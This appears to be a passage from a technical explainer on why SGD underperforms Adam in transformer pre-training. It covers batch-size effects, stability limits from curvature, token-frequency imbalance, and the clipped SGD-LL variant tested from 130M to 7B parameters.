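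If gradient noise were the main reason SGD trails Adam, the gap should shrink as larger batches average the noise away. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* on two image tasks and three language tasks, increasing the batch up to the whole dataset, which removes sampling noise. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and repeated every run with three seeds. The gap didn't shrink with full batches, and on the language tasks it tended to grow.

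The curves for individual batch sizes show why. Beyond a certain batch size, larger batches barely changed SGD's loss at a given step, while Adam reached the same loss in fewer steps as the batch grew. Both patterns match the calculation above, in which averaging away noise speeds up sign descent but leaves SGD's average move unchanged.

Kunstner and colleagues also tried sign descent. With small batches it sometimes did worse than SGD, but in full batch with momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam. Scaling the whole gradient to a fixed length worked better than sign descent when batches were small, but worse in full batch.

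The models were small, the learning rate was constant, and the comparison used only training loss, so the experiment is far from modern pre-training. But Srećković and colleagues also found, at 160M parameters, that the gap was smaller when there was more noise. Heavy-tailed noise may still matter in small-batch training. Kunstner and colleagues don't rule it out, and Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues show in theory that SGD diverges under noise of infinite variance while sign descent is barely affected. But heavy tails can't be the main cause of the gap, because the gap is widest where the noise is lowest.

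### The crossover batch size

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the same dependence on batch size holds outside language. They fixed the number of training samples, tuned learning rate and momentum at each batch size, and compared final training losses for transformers and older designs on four kinds of data. In most cases SGD reached a lower loss at small batch sizes and Adam did at large ones. They call the point where Adam overtakes SGD the crossover batch size.

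| Data | Model | Which optimizer was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | GPT-style transformer | SGD at small batches, Adam by about 8% at 1,024 sequences |
| Molecules | Graph transformer | Shift towards Adam, which led by about 20% at 1,024 molecules |
| Images (ImageNet-21K) | Vision transformer | SGD by about 12% at 256 images, with the crossover far later than for text |
| Images (ImageNet-21K) | ResNet50 | SGD, even at 65,536 images |
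| Human genome | GPT-style transformer | Adam, even at one sequence |

The dependence on batch size isn't specific to next-token prediction, because it also appears in the molecule task, where the model predicts a number instead of a token. The last two rows have no crossover within the range tested.

Network design also moves the crossover. At 1,024 images per batch, SGD's loss on ResNet50 was 13% lower than Adam's. After Zhang and colleagues changed the normalization, activation function and type of convolution to match ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, Adam was ahead by 12% at the same batch size.

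### A model with two norms

To explain the crossover, Zhang and colleagues compare theoretical upper bounds for two simplified optimizers, both with momentum. SGD with the gradient scaled to a fixed length represents clipped SGD, and sign descent represents Adam.

The bounds depend on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. This rate differs between the optimizers because their steps have different shapes. $L_2$ limits the change for a step of Euclidean length 1, and $L_\infty$ limits it for a step that moves every weight by at most 1. For a quadratic loss with separate curvatures $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along its $d$ weights, $L_2$ is the largest absolute curvature and $L_\infty$ is the sum of the absolute curvatures. Their ratio $r=L_\infty/L_2$ lies between 1 and $d$, and it is small when a few directions are much sharper than the rest.

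Let $\delta_0$ be the initial distance from the lowest possible loss and $\sigma$ the size of the gradient noise. The bound for sign descent minus the bound for SGD is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_U=\;&\underbrace{\frac{(\sigma^2\delta_0)^{1/4}}{T^{1/4}}\Big((dL_\infty)^{1/4}-L_2^{1/4}\Big)}_{\text{independent of the batch size}}
+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\delta_0TB}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sqrt{L_\infty}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{L_2}}\Big)}_{\text{shrinks as the batch grows}}\\
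&+\underbrace{\frac{\delta_0^{3/4}B}{\sqrt\sigma\,T^{3/4}}\Big(\frac{L_\infty^{3/4}}{d^{1/4}}-L_2^{3/4}\Big)}_{\text{grows with the batch}}
\end{aligned}
$$

A positive value favours SGD. The first two terms are always positive. If $r<d^{1/3}$, the third is negative and grows in magnitude with the batch size, so sign descent leads once the batch is large enough. At smaller batch sizes, either method can lead, depending on the noise and the other constants. If $r>d^{1/3}$, all three terms are positive and SGD leads at every batch size. Zhang and colleagues place the genome runs in the first case and ResNet50 in the second.

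With 1,000 weights, $d^{1/3}=10$. If the curvatures fall off as $1, \frac12, \frac13,\dots$, their sum is about 7.5 times the largest, so a crossover is possible. If they fall off more slowly, as $1, \frac1{\sqrt2}, \frac1{\sqrt3},\dots$, their sum is about 62 times the largest, and SGD does better throughout.

One weakness of this comparison is that the two bounds limit different quantities. The SGD bound limits the Euclidean length of the gradient, while the sign descent bound limits the sum of its absolute entries. For 1,000 entries of equal size, the sum is about 32 times the length. SGD can therefore have the lower bound without being the better optimizer, and the model can't be used to predict the batch size at which the lead should change. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure $r$ for their networks, so they sorted the experiments into groups after seeing the results.

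Minimizing each bound separately over batch size gives a more robust prediction, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the two bounds measure the gradient. Both bounds have the form $a+b/\sqrt B+cB$, and the best batch size for sign descent is $(d/r)^{5/6}$ times as large as SGD's, or about 59 times in the example with $r\approx7.5$. Orvieto similarly concludes from the same theory that methods like sign descent have an optimal batch size, whereas for SGD a batch size of 1 is already optimal.

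### Consequences for the effective-rate argument

The sweeps support the view that plain SGD moves too little in large-batch pre-training, but they also narrow the claim that pre-training needs large effective rates. A run seems to need a large cumulative rate, which it can reach with a few large steps or many small ones. At 1,024 tokens per batch, Adam's typical effective rate of 340 would fall to about 15 at the same base rate, and to about 5 if its base rate were three times lower. Even the lower figure is about ten times SGD's 0.5, yet SGD's loss comes close to Adam's at that batch size.

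But the number of steps can't explain everything. Adam still beat SGD on the genome model with one sequence per batch, which took about 2.6 million steps, and SGD still beat Adam on ResNet50 with 65,536 images per batch, which took only about 800. SGD may have done well on ResNet50 because convolutional networks have much lower weight-to-gradient ratios, which let it change the weights substantially in a few steps. The genome result has no similar explanation, which suggests that Adam has some other advantage.

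Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that SGD trails Adam even after the weights have moved far from their starting point. They trained a 50M language model with Adam, saved it at several points between 10% and 70% of the run, and continued from each with either Adam or SGD. Both continuations used a decaying learning rate, tuned separately. SGD did only about as well as the original Adam run, which used a constant learning rate, while Adam reached a clearly lower loss.

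Like the longer runs, the batch-size results can't show whether SGD trails Adam because its steps are too small or because their directions are poor. Srećković and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on experiments that combine one optimizer's direction with the other's step length.

Using small batches to help SGD also wastes hardware capacity. Marek and colleagues measured a 30% to 70% drop in hardware utilization at one or two sequences per batch, and they note that fully using a large cluster can take millions of tokens per step. With batches that large, SGD can make up for taking fewer steps only with a higher learning rate.

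## Why SGD's learning rate cannot simply be raised

In the 130M example, plain SGD diverges at base learning rates above about 0.5, although its short steps suggest that it needs a rate closer to 100. Training usually diverges when the step is too large for the curvature of the loss in some direction.

### The stability limit

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For a single weight with the loss $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, the curvature is $\lambda$ and the gradient is $\lambda w$, so a step of gradient descent gives

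$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\lambda w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum at zero as long as $1-\eta\lambda$ stays between $-1$ and $1$. Above $\eta=2/\lambda$, every step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther from it. With many weights, the largest curvature sets the limit for all of them.

Pan and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers*, illustrate the problem with a loss that in two dimensions is $100x^2+y^2$. Its curvature is 200 along $x$ and 2 along $y$, so the learning rate can't exceed $2/200=0.01$. Starting from $x=y=1$, gradient descent gives:

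| Learning rate | $x$ after 50 steps | $y$ after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.009 | 0.00001 | 0.40 |
| 0.011 | 9,100 | 0.33 |

At the highest stable rate, $y$ is still more than a third of its starting distance from the minimum. A rate of 0.5 would bring $y$ to the minimum in one step, but it would multiply $x$ by $-99$ at every step. With a rate of 0.005 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$, both weights reach the minimum in one step.

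Adam's division gives the two weights the right ratio of effective learning rates here. At the starting point the gradient is 200 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, so dividing by the gradient's size makes the effective rate for $y$ 100 times higher than for $x$. This works only because the weight with the larger gradient also has the larger curvature.

Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ raises the learning rate limit from $2/\lambda$ to $38/\lambda$. Near the limit, the gradient flips sign at every step, and momentum's running average shrinks these alternating gradients to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)=1/19$ of their size.

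### What a limit of 0.5 implies

If the loss of the 130M model were a fixed quadratic, a learning rate limit of 0.5 would imply a largest curvature of about $38/0.5=76$. A learning rate of 100 would be stable only if no direction had a curvature above 0.38.

In the same picture, the cumulative learning rate determines which directions SGD has time to follow. It is 1,250 in this run, so a weight with a low curvature $\lambda$ keeps about $e^{-1{,}250\lambda}$ of its initial distance from the minimum. That is 37% at a curvature of 0.0008 and 88% at 0.0001. SGD therefore barely moves along any direction whose curvature is much less than a hundred-thousandth of the largest. With a peak rate of 100, SGD could make the same progress along directions 200 times flatter.

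The curvature of a transformer's loss changes during training and can differ a lot depending on the path the optimizer takes. Noisy gradients can also cause divergence at learning rates below the theoretical limit. The estimate of 76 is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### Spikes in a layer's gradient

Glentis and colleagues found two irregularities in the gradients of the 130M model that could make large learning rates unstable. One is a sudden jump in a whole layer's gradient norm, most often early in training. The jump enlarges SGD's step in proportion, while Adam dampens it by dividing by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

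For a layer with the average weight-to-gradient ratio, a gradient 100 times the usual size changes the layer by 0.2% of its norm at a learning rate of 0.5, and momentum spreads that change over the next ten or so steps. At a learning rate of 100, the same spike would change the layer by 43% of its norm, which could easily wreck it.

Spikes could therefore plausibly prevent SGD from using a learning rate of 100, but they explain less convincingly why it fails at 1. They can also result from instability rather than cause it. In the quadratic above, a learning rate of 0.011 makes the gradient along $x$ grow by 20% at every step, which would look like a spike in a plot of gradient norms.

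### Imbalance between token classes

The other irregularity is in the output layer, where frequent tokens have much larger gradients than rare ones. The theorem by Glentis and colleagues that links gradient size to token frequency covers early training, when the model still gives the tokens in question very little probability. It assumes that the average of $p_j(h)^2\lVert h\rVert^2$ is at most $\frac{c^2}{B^2}\,\mathbb E\lVert h\rVert^2$, with $c$ much smaller than the batch size $B$, counted in tokens. For a token with frequency $q_j$, the squared gradient norm then satisfies

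$$\mathbb E\lVert g_j\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{q_j s_j^2}{2B}-\frac{c^2}{B^2}\,\mathbb E\lVert h\rVert^2$$

where $s_j^2$ is again the average of $\lVert h\rVert^2$ over the positions where token $j$ comes next. The proof starts from the earlier split of the gradient into a background part and an occurrence part. The squared length of their difference is at least half the squared occurrence part minus the squared background part, and the squared occurrence part averages at least $q_js_j^2/B$.

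A matching upper bound makes it possible to compare two tokens:

$$\mathbb E\lVert g_j\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2q_js_j^2}{B}+2q_j^2\lVert m_j\rVert^2+\frac{2c^2}{B^2}\,\mathbb E\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Here $m_j$ is the average hidden vector before token $j$. Suppose that one token makes up 1% of the text and another makes up one in a million, that all hidden vectors have length 1, and that the background is negligible. With 524,288 tokens per batch:

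- The frequent token's squared gradient norm is at least $0.01/(2\times524{,}288)\approx9.5\times10^{-9}$.
- The rare token's is at most $3.8\times10^{-12}+2\times10^{-12}=5.8\times10^{-12}$.

The frequencies differ by a factor of 10,000, and the theorem guarantees a factor of at least 1,600 between the squared norms, or 40 between the norms. The true ratio can be much larger, because frequent tokens also have a systematic gradient at first.

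But the background isn't always negligible. At initialization, every token has a probability of about $1/32{,}000$, whose square is $9.8\times10^{-10}$. Including this term in both bounds reduces the guaranteed factor between the squared norms from 1,600 to about 4. The theorem gives a strong guarantee only while the model has learned that the rare token is rare but not yet that the frequent token is frequent, and that can't last long.

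The imbalance itself doesn't depend on this window. Even when the model predicts a frequent token perfectly, chance in which token comes next leaves a squared gradient norm of

$$\frac1B\,\mathbb E\big[q_j(h)(1-q_j(h))\lVert h\rVert^2\big]$$

This is also roughly proportional to the token's frequency, unless the context almost determines the next token. Glentis and colleagues found that the disparity grew with the batch size.

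Further runs removed one irregularity at a time to test which one limits the learning rate. One set capped the size of each layer's update, which suppresses spikes. Another capped the momentum of each token class in the output layer.

| Final validation loss | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on layer updates only | 5.06 | 7.29 (diverged) | 7.12 (diverged) |
| Cap on token classes only | 5.00 | 4.52 | 6.35 (diverged) |

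Capping layer updates alone did not raise SGD's learning rate limit of 0.5. Capping the token classes alone raised it to somewhere between 1 and 5, and the higher rate lowered the loss. The token imbalance therefore seems to set the 0.5 limit. Spikes or other large layer updates limit SGD at slightly higher rates, since it could use a rate of 100 only with both caps.

### Rare tokens learned slowly

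A large gradient doesn't make training unstable by itself, because the stability limit depends on curvature. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, connect the two. In the output layer, a single position contributes the following curvature to the weight vector of token $k$:

$$p_k(h)\,\big(1-p_k(h)\big)\,hh^\top$$

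The loss has high curvature with respect to a token's weight vector if the model often considers that token likely, and low curvature if it almost never does. Once the model assigns most of its probability to the right tokens, both the gradient and the curvature for a token's weight vector are roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam divides by gradient size, so it also approximately corrects for curvature.

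A rough calculation suggests that the output layer alone could limit the learning rate to about 0.5. The hidden vectors in the 130M model have 768 entries, and the normalization before the output layer initially gives them a squared length of about 768. For a token with a probability of 5% at every position, the curvature is at most $0.05\times0.95\times768\approx36$, which it reaches if all the hidden vectors point the same way. With momentum, this curvature limits the learning rate to about 1. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the curvature is at most 0.0008, which is around the level where SGD starts to make less progress within 5,000 steps.

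Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the resulting slowness with a loss that averages one simple quadratic per token, weighted by its frequency $\pi_k$:

$$f(w)=\sum_k\frac{\pi_k}{2}\,w_k^2,\qquad w_k^{(t)}=(1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

If the most frequent token has $\pi_1=5\%$, the learning rate must stay below 40. At a rate just under that limit, a token with a frequency of one in a million covers only 18% of its distance to the minimum in 5,000 steps.

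Learning rare tokens slowly matters because together they make up a large share of the text. Under Zipf's law, the $k$th most common token appears with frequency proportional to $1/k$. In a vocabulary of 32,000, tokens outside the top thousand would account for about 32% of the text, even though each makes up less than 0.01%.

An experiment by Kunstner and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them.

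They then created the same imbalance in images. To MNIST's handwritten digits, which have about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, they added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a barcode in a corner. Gradient descent learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both. On the original dataset, both optimizers drove the loss to zero. A ResNet trained on ImageNet photos showed a similar contrast between balanced and Zipf-like classes.

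The problem also appeared when gradient descent used the whole dataset at every step, so small batches that miss rare classes aren't the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD.

Kunstner and colleagues also prove that rare classes learn slowly in a simplified problem where all examples of a class are identical and different classes don't overlap. With infinitely small steps, the loss on class $k$ falls like $1/(\pi_kt)$ under gradient descent, so a class 1,000 times as rare takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency. The theorem explains slow learning but not the limit on the learning rate, because a single huge step would solve this simplified problem. The limit comes from the curvature of frequent tokens, and it makes rare tokens learn slowly.

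*What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?* (Milligan, 2025), a thesis by a co-author of the study, extends the idea from outputs to inputs. Gradient descent also failed on networks for graph data when the input features were imbalanced, while Adam still worked. This may matter for language models too, because the input embedding has a separate vector for each token.

### Tests of the rare-token explanation

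Srećković and colleagues repeated the analysis by token frequency at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 sequences. The mix of frequent and rare tokens was similar at both sizes. At 1,024, SGD was behind Adam in every frequency group, and furthest behind on rare tokens. At 64, rare tokens caused no extra gap. They conclude that token imbalance alone can't explain the gap, because it should hurt SGD at any batch size.

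That conclusion is too strong if imbalance acts by slowing progress per step. On the same number of tokens, the smaller batch allowed 16 times as many steps, which gave slowly learned tokens more time to catch up. The re-test does show that imbalance causes trouble only when the number of steps is limited.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues provide stronger counterevidence with their genome model, whose five tokens include no rare ones for SGD to learn slowly. SGD's loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's at 256 sequences per batch. A gap also appeared both times they grouped the DNA letters into longer tokens, which increased the vocabulary to 257 and then 4,097 entries and made token frequencies uneven. Something other than token imbalance must therefore be able to cause the gap.

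Reproducing the original ImageNet experiment with artificially imbalanced classes, using an image transformer, gave a gap of 0.183 in training loss between SGD and Adam. Switching to a newer design, including a different activation function and a convolutional first layer, and capping the gradient norm at 1 shrank the gap by 93% to 0.012, with SGD ahead for most of the run. The class imbalance was unchanged, so imbalance isn't enough to produce a large gap.

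This result is still compatible with a limit on the learning rate, because capping the gradient and making the first layer more stable could both let SGD take larger steps. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues changed the design and the training recipe together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

### Curvature that differs between blocks

Curvature can also vary between the parts of a network for reasons unrelated to token frequency. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimated the distribution of curvatures in transformers and in convolutional networks (CNNs). Over the whole network, the distributions looked much alike for the two kinds. Within a CNN, the individual weight matrices, or blocks, also had similar distributions, but a transformer's embedding, attention and feed-forward blocks had very different ones.

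They summarized this in a score, measured at initialization, that is higher when the blocks differ more:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| VGG16 (CNN) | 0.09 |
| ResNet18 (CNN) | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, already pre-trained | 18.84 |
| MLP-Mixer (image model without attention) | 34.90 |
| BERT | 53.38 |
| GPT-2, untrained | 83.23 |
| ViT-base (image transformer) | 286.41 |

SGD generally trailed Adam by more on models with higher scores. SGD also did worse on a small four-layer network as Zhang, Chen and colleagues rescaled its layers to be less alike. The pre-trained GPT-2 had a lower score, which fits the finding that SGD works better for fine-tuning than for pre-training.

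Their clearest experiment uses two quadratic losses with nine weights in three blocks. Both have the same nine curvatures, arranged differently:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4,998, 4,999, 5,000 |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4,998 | 2, 100, 4,999 | 3, 101, 5,000 |

Gradient descent was far behind Adam when the blocks differed from one another and about level with it when they were similar. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient descent using one learning rate for all blocks.

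How the curvatures are arranged across blocks doesn't affect the speed of gradient descent with a single learning rate, which depends only on the curvatures themselves. In both arrangements the learning rate must stay below $2/5{,}000=0.0004$, and shrinking the distance to the minimum tenfold along the flattest direction takes about 5,800 steps. The arrangement does affect how much an optimizer can gain from several learning rates. If the blocks differ, each can have its own rate, and even the slowest block would need only four steps for the same reduction. If the blocks are similar, each contains a curvature near 5,000, so separate rates would barely help.

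Differences between blocks therefore help explain when an optimizer with many learning rates can escape SGD's limit, but not why SGD has that limit. The theory of Zhang, Chen and colleagues supports this reading, although it covers a version of Adam that sets its per-parameter rates from the first gradient and never updates them. They estimate that this version could be about five times as fast as gradient descent on the quadratic with different blocks.

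The score is a flawed predictor of the gap because it is measured before training and so can't account for the dependence on batch size. Srećković and colleagues added gradient noise to the same kind of quadratic and varied the batch size. Adam gained from larger batches whether the blocks were similar or different, while SGD didn't. The gap was still largest with different blocks.

Image transformers are the other problem. ViT-base had the highest score of all the models, so SGD should do especially badly on it. Yet SGD beat Adam on the image transformer that Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21K. Their model was smaller and newer in design, and its score may have been lower. Still, the result shows that a transformer with many different kinds of layers doesn't always favour Adam.

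### Curvature along SGD's own direction

The largest curvature matters to SGD only if its steps point in that direction. Pan and Li therefore measured the curvature along the direction of each update. If $u$ is the update scaled to length 1 and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the directional sharpness is $u^\top Hu$. A step of length $s$ in that direction changes the loss by approximately

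$$s\,\nabla f^\top u+\tfrac12 s^2\,u^\top Hu$$

In the second-order Taylor expansion of the change in loss from one update, the first term is negative when the update points downhill. The second term grows with the square of the step length, so when sharpness is high, long steps either fail to lower the loss or raise it.

In the toy loss $100x^2+y^2$ at $x=y=1$, gradient descent moves almost entirely along $x$, the steep direction, where the sharpness is 200. Its best step lowers the loss from 101 to about 1. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount. Its direction is less steep, but the sharpness along it is only 101, and its best step reaches the minimum. The starting point favours sign descent here, but the example shows that the steepest direction doesn't always allow the largest decrease in loss.

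Pan and Li measured the sharpness of the loss along several optimizers' update directions while training a small T5 transformer to translate between English and French. They computed every optimizer's update at the same points on the same path, so the differences come from the updates and not from the optimizers following different paths.

| Optimizer | Directional sharpness |
|---|---|
| SGD | 8.67 |
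| SGD, each weight matrix's update scaled to a fixed size | 0.72 |
| SGD, largest 10% of gradient entries capped | 0.53 |
| Adam | 0.25 |

SGD's update direction was about 34 times sharper than Adam's. A small share of the weights seems to cause most of this sharpness, since capping only the largest 10% of gradient entries reduced the sharpness by a factor of 16. About half of the momentum entries were between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$ in size, while a minority reached $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ and accounted for most of the gradient norm.

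Without momentum, an SGD step lowers the loss only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the directional sharpness. For a sharpness of 8.67, that limit is about 0.23. The model and data are too different for a close comparison with the limit of 0.5 in the 130M example, and Pan and Li used momentum, but the calculation shows how learning rates far below 100 can still be too high for a transformer.

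Srećković and colleagues repeated the measurement at two batch sizes. At 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD's updates pointed less directly downhill than Adam's and had a higher sharpness term. Together, the two terms predicted little progress or even a rising loss. At 64 sequences, where SGD did well, both terms closely matched Adam's.

Directional sharpness therefore tracks whether SGD is working, but it doesn't explain why the sharp directions exist or why small batches avoid them. The sharpness term in this re-test also includes the length of the step, so a poorly chosen learning rate would raise it too. The measure describes how the learning rate is limited, but not why. In the output layer, the cause could be the high curvature of frequent tokens.

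### Where in the network the problem lies

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested how much different layers matter by training some with Adam and the rest with SGD. They used their 50M language model at 1,024 sequences per batch, and tuned the learning rate and momentum for each combination.

| Layers trained with Adam | Final training loss | Above full Adam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 8.5% |
| Normalization layers | 3.962 | 7.6% |
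| Input embedding | 3.891 | 5.6% |
| Output layer | 3.780 | 2.6% |
| Output and normalization layers | 3.737 | 1.5% |
| Output layer, normalization layers and input embedding | 3.719 | 1.0% |
| All | 3.683 | 0% |

Using Adam for only the output layer removed 69% of the gap, which fits the evidence that token imbalance limits the learning rate. Using it for only the input embedding, the other layer with a separate vector for each token, removed 33%. Little of the gap remained in the second-to-last row, even though SGD still trained all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

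These losses don't show how Adam helped. It may have handled the most unstable layer, which let SGD use a higher rate on the others, or it may simply have trained the output layer better. The overall gap was also much smaller than in the 130M example, where the other layers may matter more.

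## What happens when SGD takes large steps

In the 130M example, neither a cap on layer updates nor a cap on token classes is enough alone for SGD to run at a learning rate of 5. SGD-LL combines the two caps and runs at a learning rate of 100. Glentis and colleagues built it to test their diagnosis of plain SGD and don't present it as a rival to Adam.

### The algorithm

Each step starts with the same momentum average $m_t$ as plain SGD, at $\beta=0.9$. Both caps use the same clipping operation:

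$$\operatorname{clip}_r(x)=\min\Big\{1,\frac{r}{\lVert x\rVert}\Big\}\,x$$

A vector shorter than $r$ passes through unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $r$. For every layer $\ell$ except the output layer, SGD-LL clips the update:

$$w_\ell \leftarrow w_\ell-\operatorname{clip}_\tau(\eta_t\, m_\ell)$$

Length here means the root mean square of the entries, so $\tau$ limits the typical change per weight in one step.

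The output layer gets both caps. SGD-LL first clips the momentum vector $m_i$ of each token class to an ordinary (Euclidean) length of at most $\delta$, then treats the whole layer like any other:

$$\tilde m_i=\operatorname{clip}_\delta(m_i),\qquad w_L\leftarrow w_L-\operatorname{clip}_\tau(\eta_t\,\tilde m_L)$$

The stored momentum is not clipped, so a spike stays in the average for about the next ten steps, and the caps are applied again at each of those steps.

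The layer cap applies after the multiplication by the learning rate, while the token-class cap applies before it. Raising the learning rate makes the layer cap bind at smaller momentum. It doesn't change when the token-class cap binds, but it lengthens the longest step that a token class can take. Glentis and colleagues used $\delta=0.001$ for all models and lowered $\tau$ for the larger ones:

| Model | Learning rate $\eta$ | Layer cap $\tau$ | Typical momentum entry at which the layer cap binds, $\tau/\eta$ | Longest step for one token class, $\eta\delta$ |
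|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 100 | 0.0005 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1 |
| 350M | 200 | 0.0005 | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.2 |
| 1B | 300 | 0.0002 | $6.7\times10^{-7}$ | 0.3 |
| 7B | 300 | 0.0001 | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.3 |

### When the caps bind at a learning rate of 100

In the 130M model, the layer cap of 0.0005 is 2.5% of the usual initial weight size of 0.02. At a learning rate of 100, the cap limits a layer's update when the layer's weights are less than about 4,000 times as large as its momentum. The average weight-to-gradient ratio in this model was 23,000, so an average layer's update is about a sixth of the cap. Only a tenth of each new gradient enters the momentum, so a single gradient would have to be almost 50 times its usual size to push that layer's update over the cap.

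Some layers probably hit the cap without any spike. The lowest ratio in the run was 2,300, below 4,000, and the lowest ratios tend to occur early in training.

The token-class cap takes effect when the norm of a class's momentum exceeds 0.001. We can roughly estimate which tokens this affects by using the hidden vectors' initial squared length of 768. If the model already predicts a token as well as possible, and the token makes up a share $q$ of the text, sampling noise still gives a gradient norm of at most about $\sqrt{768\,q/524{,}288}$. Momentum averaging reduces this to 23% of its value, so it exceeds 0.001 only if $q$ is above 1.3%. Under Zipf's law, about seven tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 are that common.

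At the start of training, the model's probabilities are wrong for almost every token, and the cap could take effect for over a thousand classes. Even then, the cap allows large steps. A token-class vector starts with a length of about 0.55, so a step of 0.1 changes it by up to 18%.

Glentis and colleagues found that SGD-LL clipped fewer than 100 of the 32,000 token classes during 98% of training in both the 130M and the 1B model. The remaining 2% is about 100 steps in the 130M run. Most of the time, SGD-LL clipped no layers.

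### Results from 130 million to 7 billion parameters

| | 130M | 350M | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 20 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per batch | 524,288 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Steps (approximate) | 5,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | 95,000 |
| **Base learning rate** | | | | |
| Adam | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Plain SGD | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
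| SGD-LL | 100 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| **Validation loss** | | | | |
| Adam | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.51 | 2.21 |
| Plain SGD | 5.07 | 4.14 | 3.95 | 3.48 |
| SGD-LL | 3.24 | 2.85 | 2.60 | 2.26 |
| **Perplexity** | | | | |
| Adam | 22.46 | 16.09 | 12.32 | 9.15 |
| Plain SGD | 158.90 | 63.22 | 51.87 | 32.32 |
| SGD-LL | 25.70 | 17.35 | 13.47 | 9.63 |
| **Loss above Adam's** | | | | |
| Plain SGD | 63% | 49% | 57% | 57% |
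| SGD-LL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| **Perplexity above Adam's** | | | | |
| Plain SGD | 607% | 293% | 321% | 253% |
| SGD-LL | 14% | 8% | 9% | 5% |

SGD-LL removed between 93% and 96% of the difference in loss at every model size. Its learning rate was 200 times plain SGD's in the smallest model and 1,200 times in the largest. The best rate for SGD-LL rose with model size, which fits the earlier calculation that Adam's effective rate also rises.

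The remaining gaps look larger in perplexity than in loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can eliminate all of the loss, and dividing by the whole loss makes a gap look small. At 7B, a loss difference of 0.05 is 2.3% of Adam's loss but raises perplexity by 5%. In his May 2026 talk, Hong described the perplexity gap as shrinking from about 50% to about 3.5%, but those numbers match the gaps in loss.

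### How much the caps do by themselves

Clipping's benefit to SGD seems to depend on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, either cap alone lowered the 130M model's loss by at most 0.07, while both caps together with a rate of 100 lowered it by 1.83.

This is good evidence that the higher rate matters, but it doesn't completely separate the effect of the rate from that of the caps. At a rate of 0.5, the layer cap binds only if the typical momentum entry exceeds 0.001, which is 200 times the threshold at a rate of 100. The caps therefore affect the update much less at the low rate, and at the high rate they could still help in ways other than allowing larger steps. Clipping a few token classes, for example, slightly changes the update's direction as well as shortening it. Runs with both caps at rates between 0.5 and 100 would show whether the loss falls steadily as the rate rises, but Glentis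 and colleagues report only the best rate for SGD-LL.

SGD-LL was also more stable than plain SGD across random seeds. Its final losses in four runs were 3.24, 3.26, 3.25 and 3.24, so its gap of about 0.13 to Adam is much larger than the variation between runs.

### A different architecture and dataset

Glentis and colleagues repeated the comparison on two models in the style of GPT-2, trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text.

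| | 125M model, 2.6 billion tokens | 355M model, 7.8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's loss | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Plain SGD's loss | 5.00 | 4.78 |
| SGD-LL's loss | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| SGD-LL's loss above Adam's | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| SGD-LL's perplexity above Adam's | about 30% | about 7% |

SGD-LL did worst on the smaller model, where its loss was 0.26 above Adam's, twice the difference in the LLaMA model of about the same size. It still removed 84% of the gap between plain SGD and Adam there, and 96% in the larger model, where its result was close to the LLaMA ones. Plain SGD was unstable in these runs, so its losses may exaggerate the starting gap.

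### Longer training

Training the 130M model for up to 20 times as many tokens narrowed SGD-LL's gap to Adam:

| Tokens | Adam's loss | SGD-LL's loss | Gap in loss | Gap in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 3.11 | 3.24 | 4.2% | 14% |
| 10.4 billion | 2.94 | 3.03 | 3.1% | 9% |
| 20.8 billion | 2.89 | 2.95 | 2.1% | 6% |
| 52 billion | 2.85 | 2.89 | 1.4% | 4% |

SGD-LL kept its learning rate of 100 and showed no loss spikes, while plain SGD still diverged at rates above 0.5.

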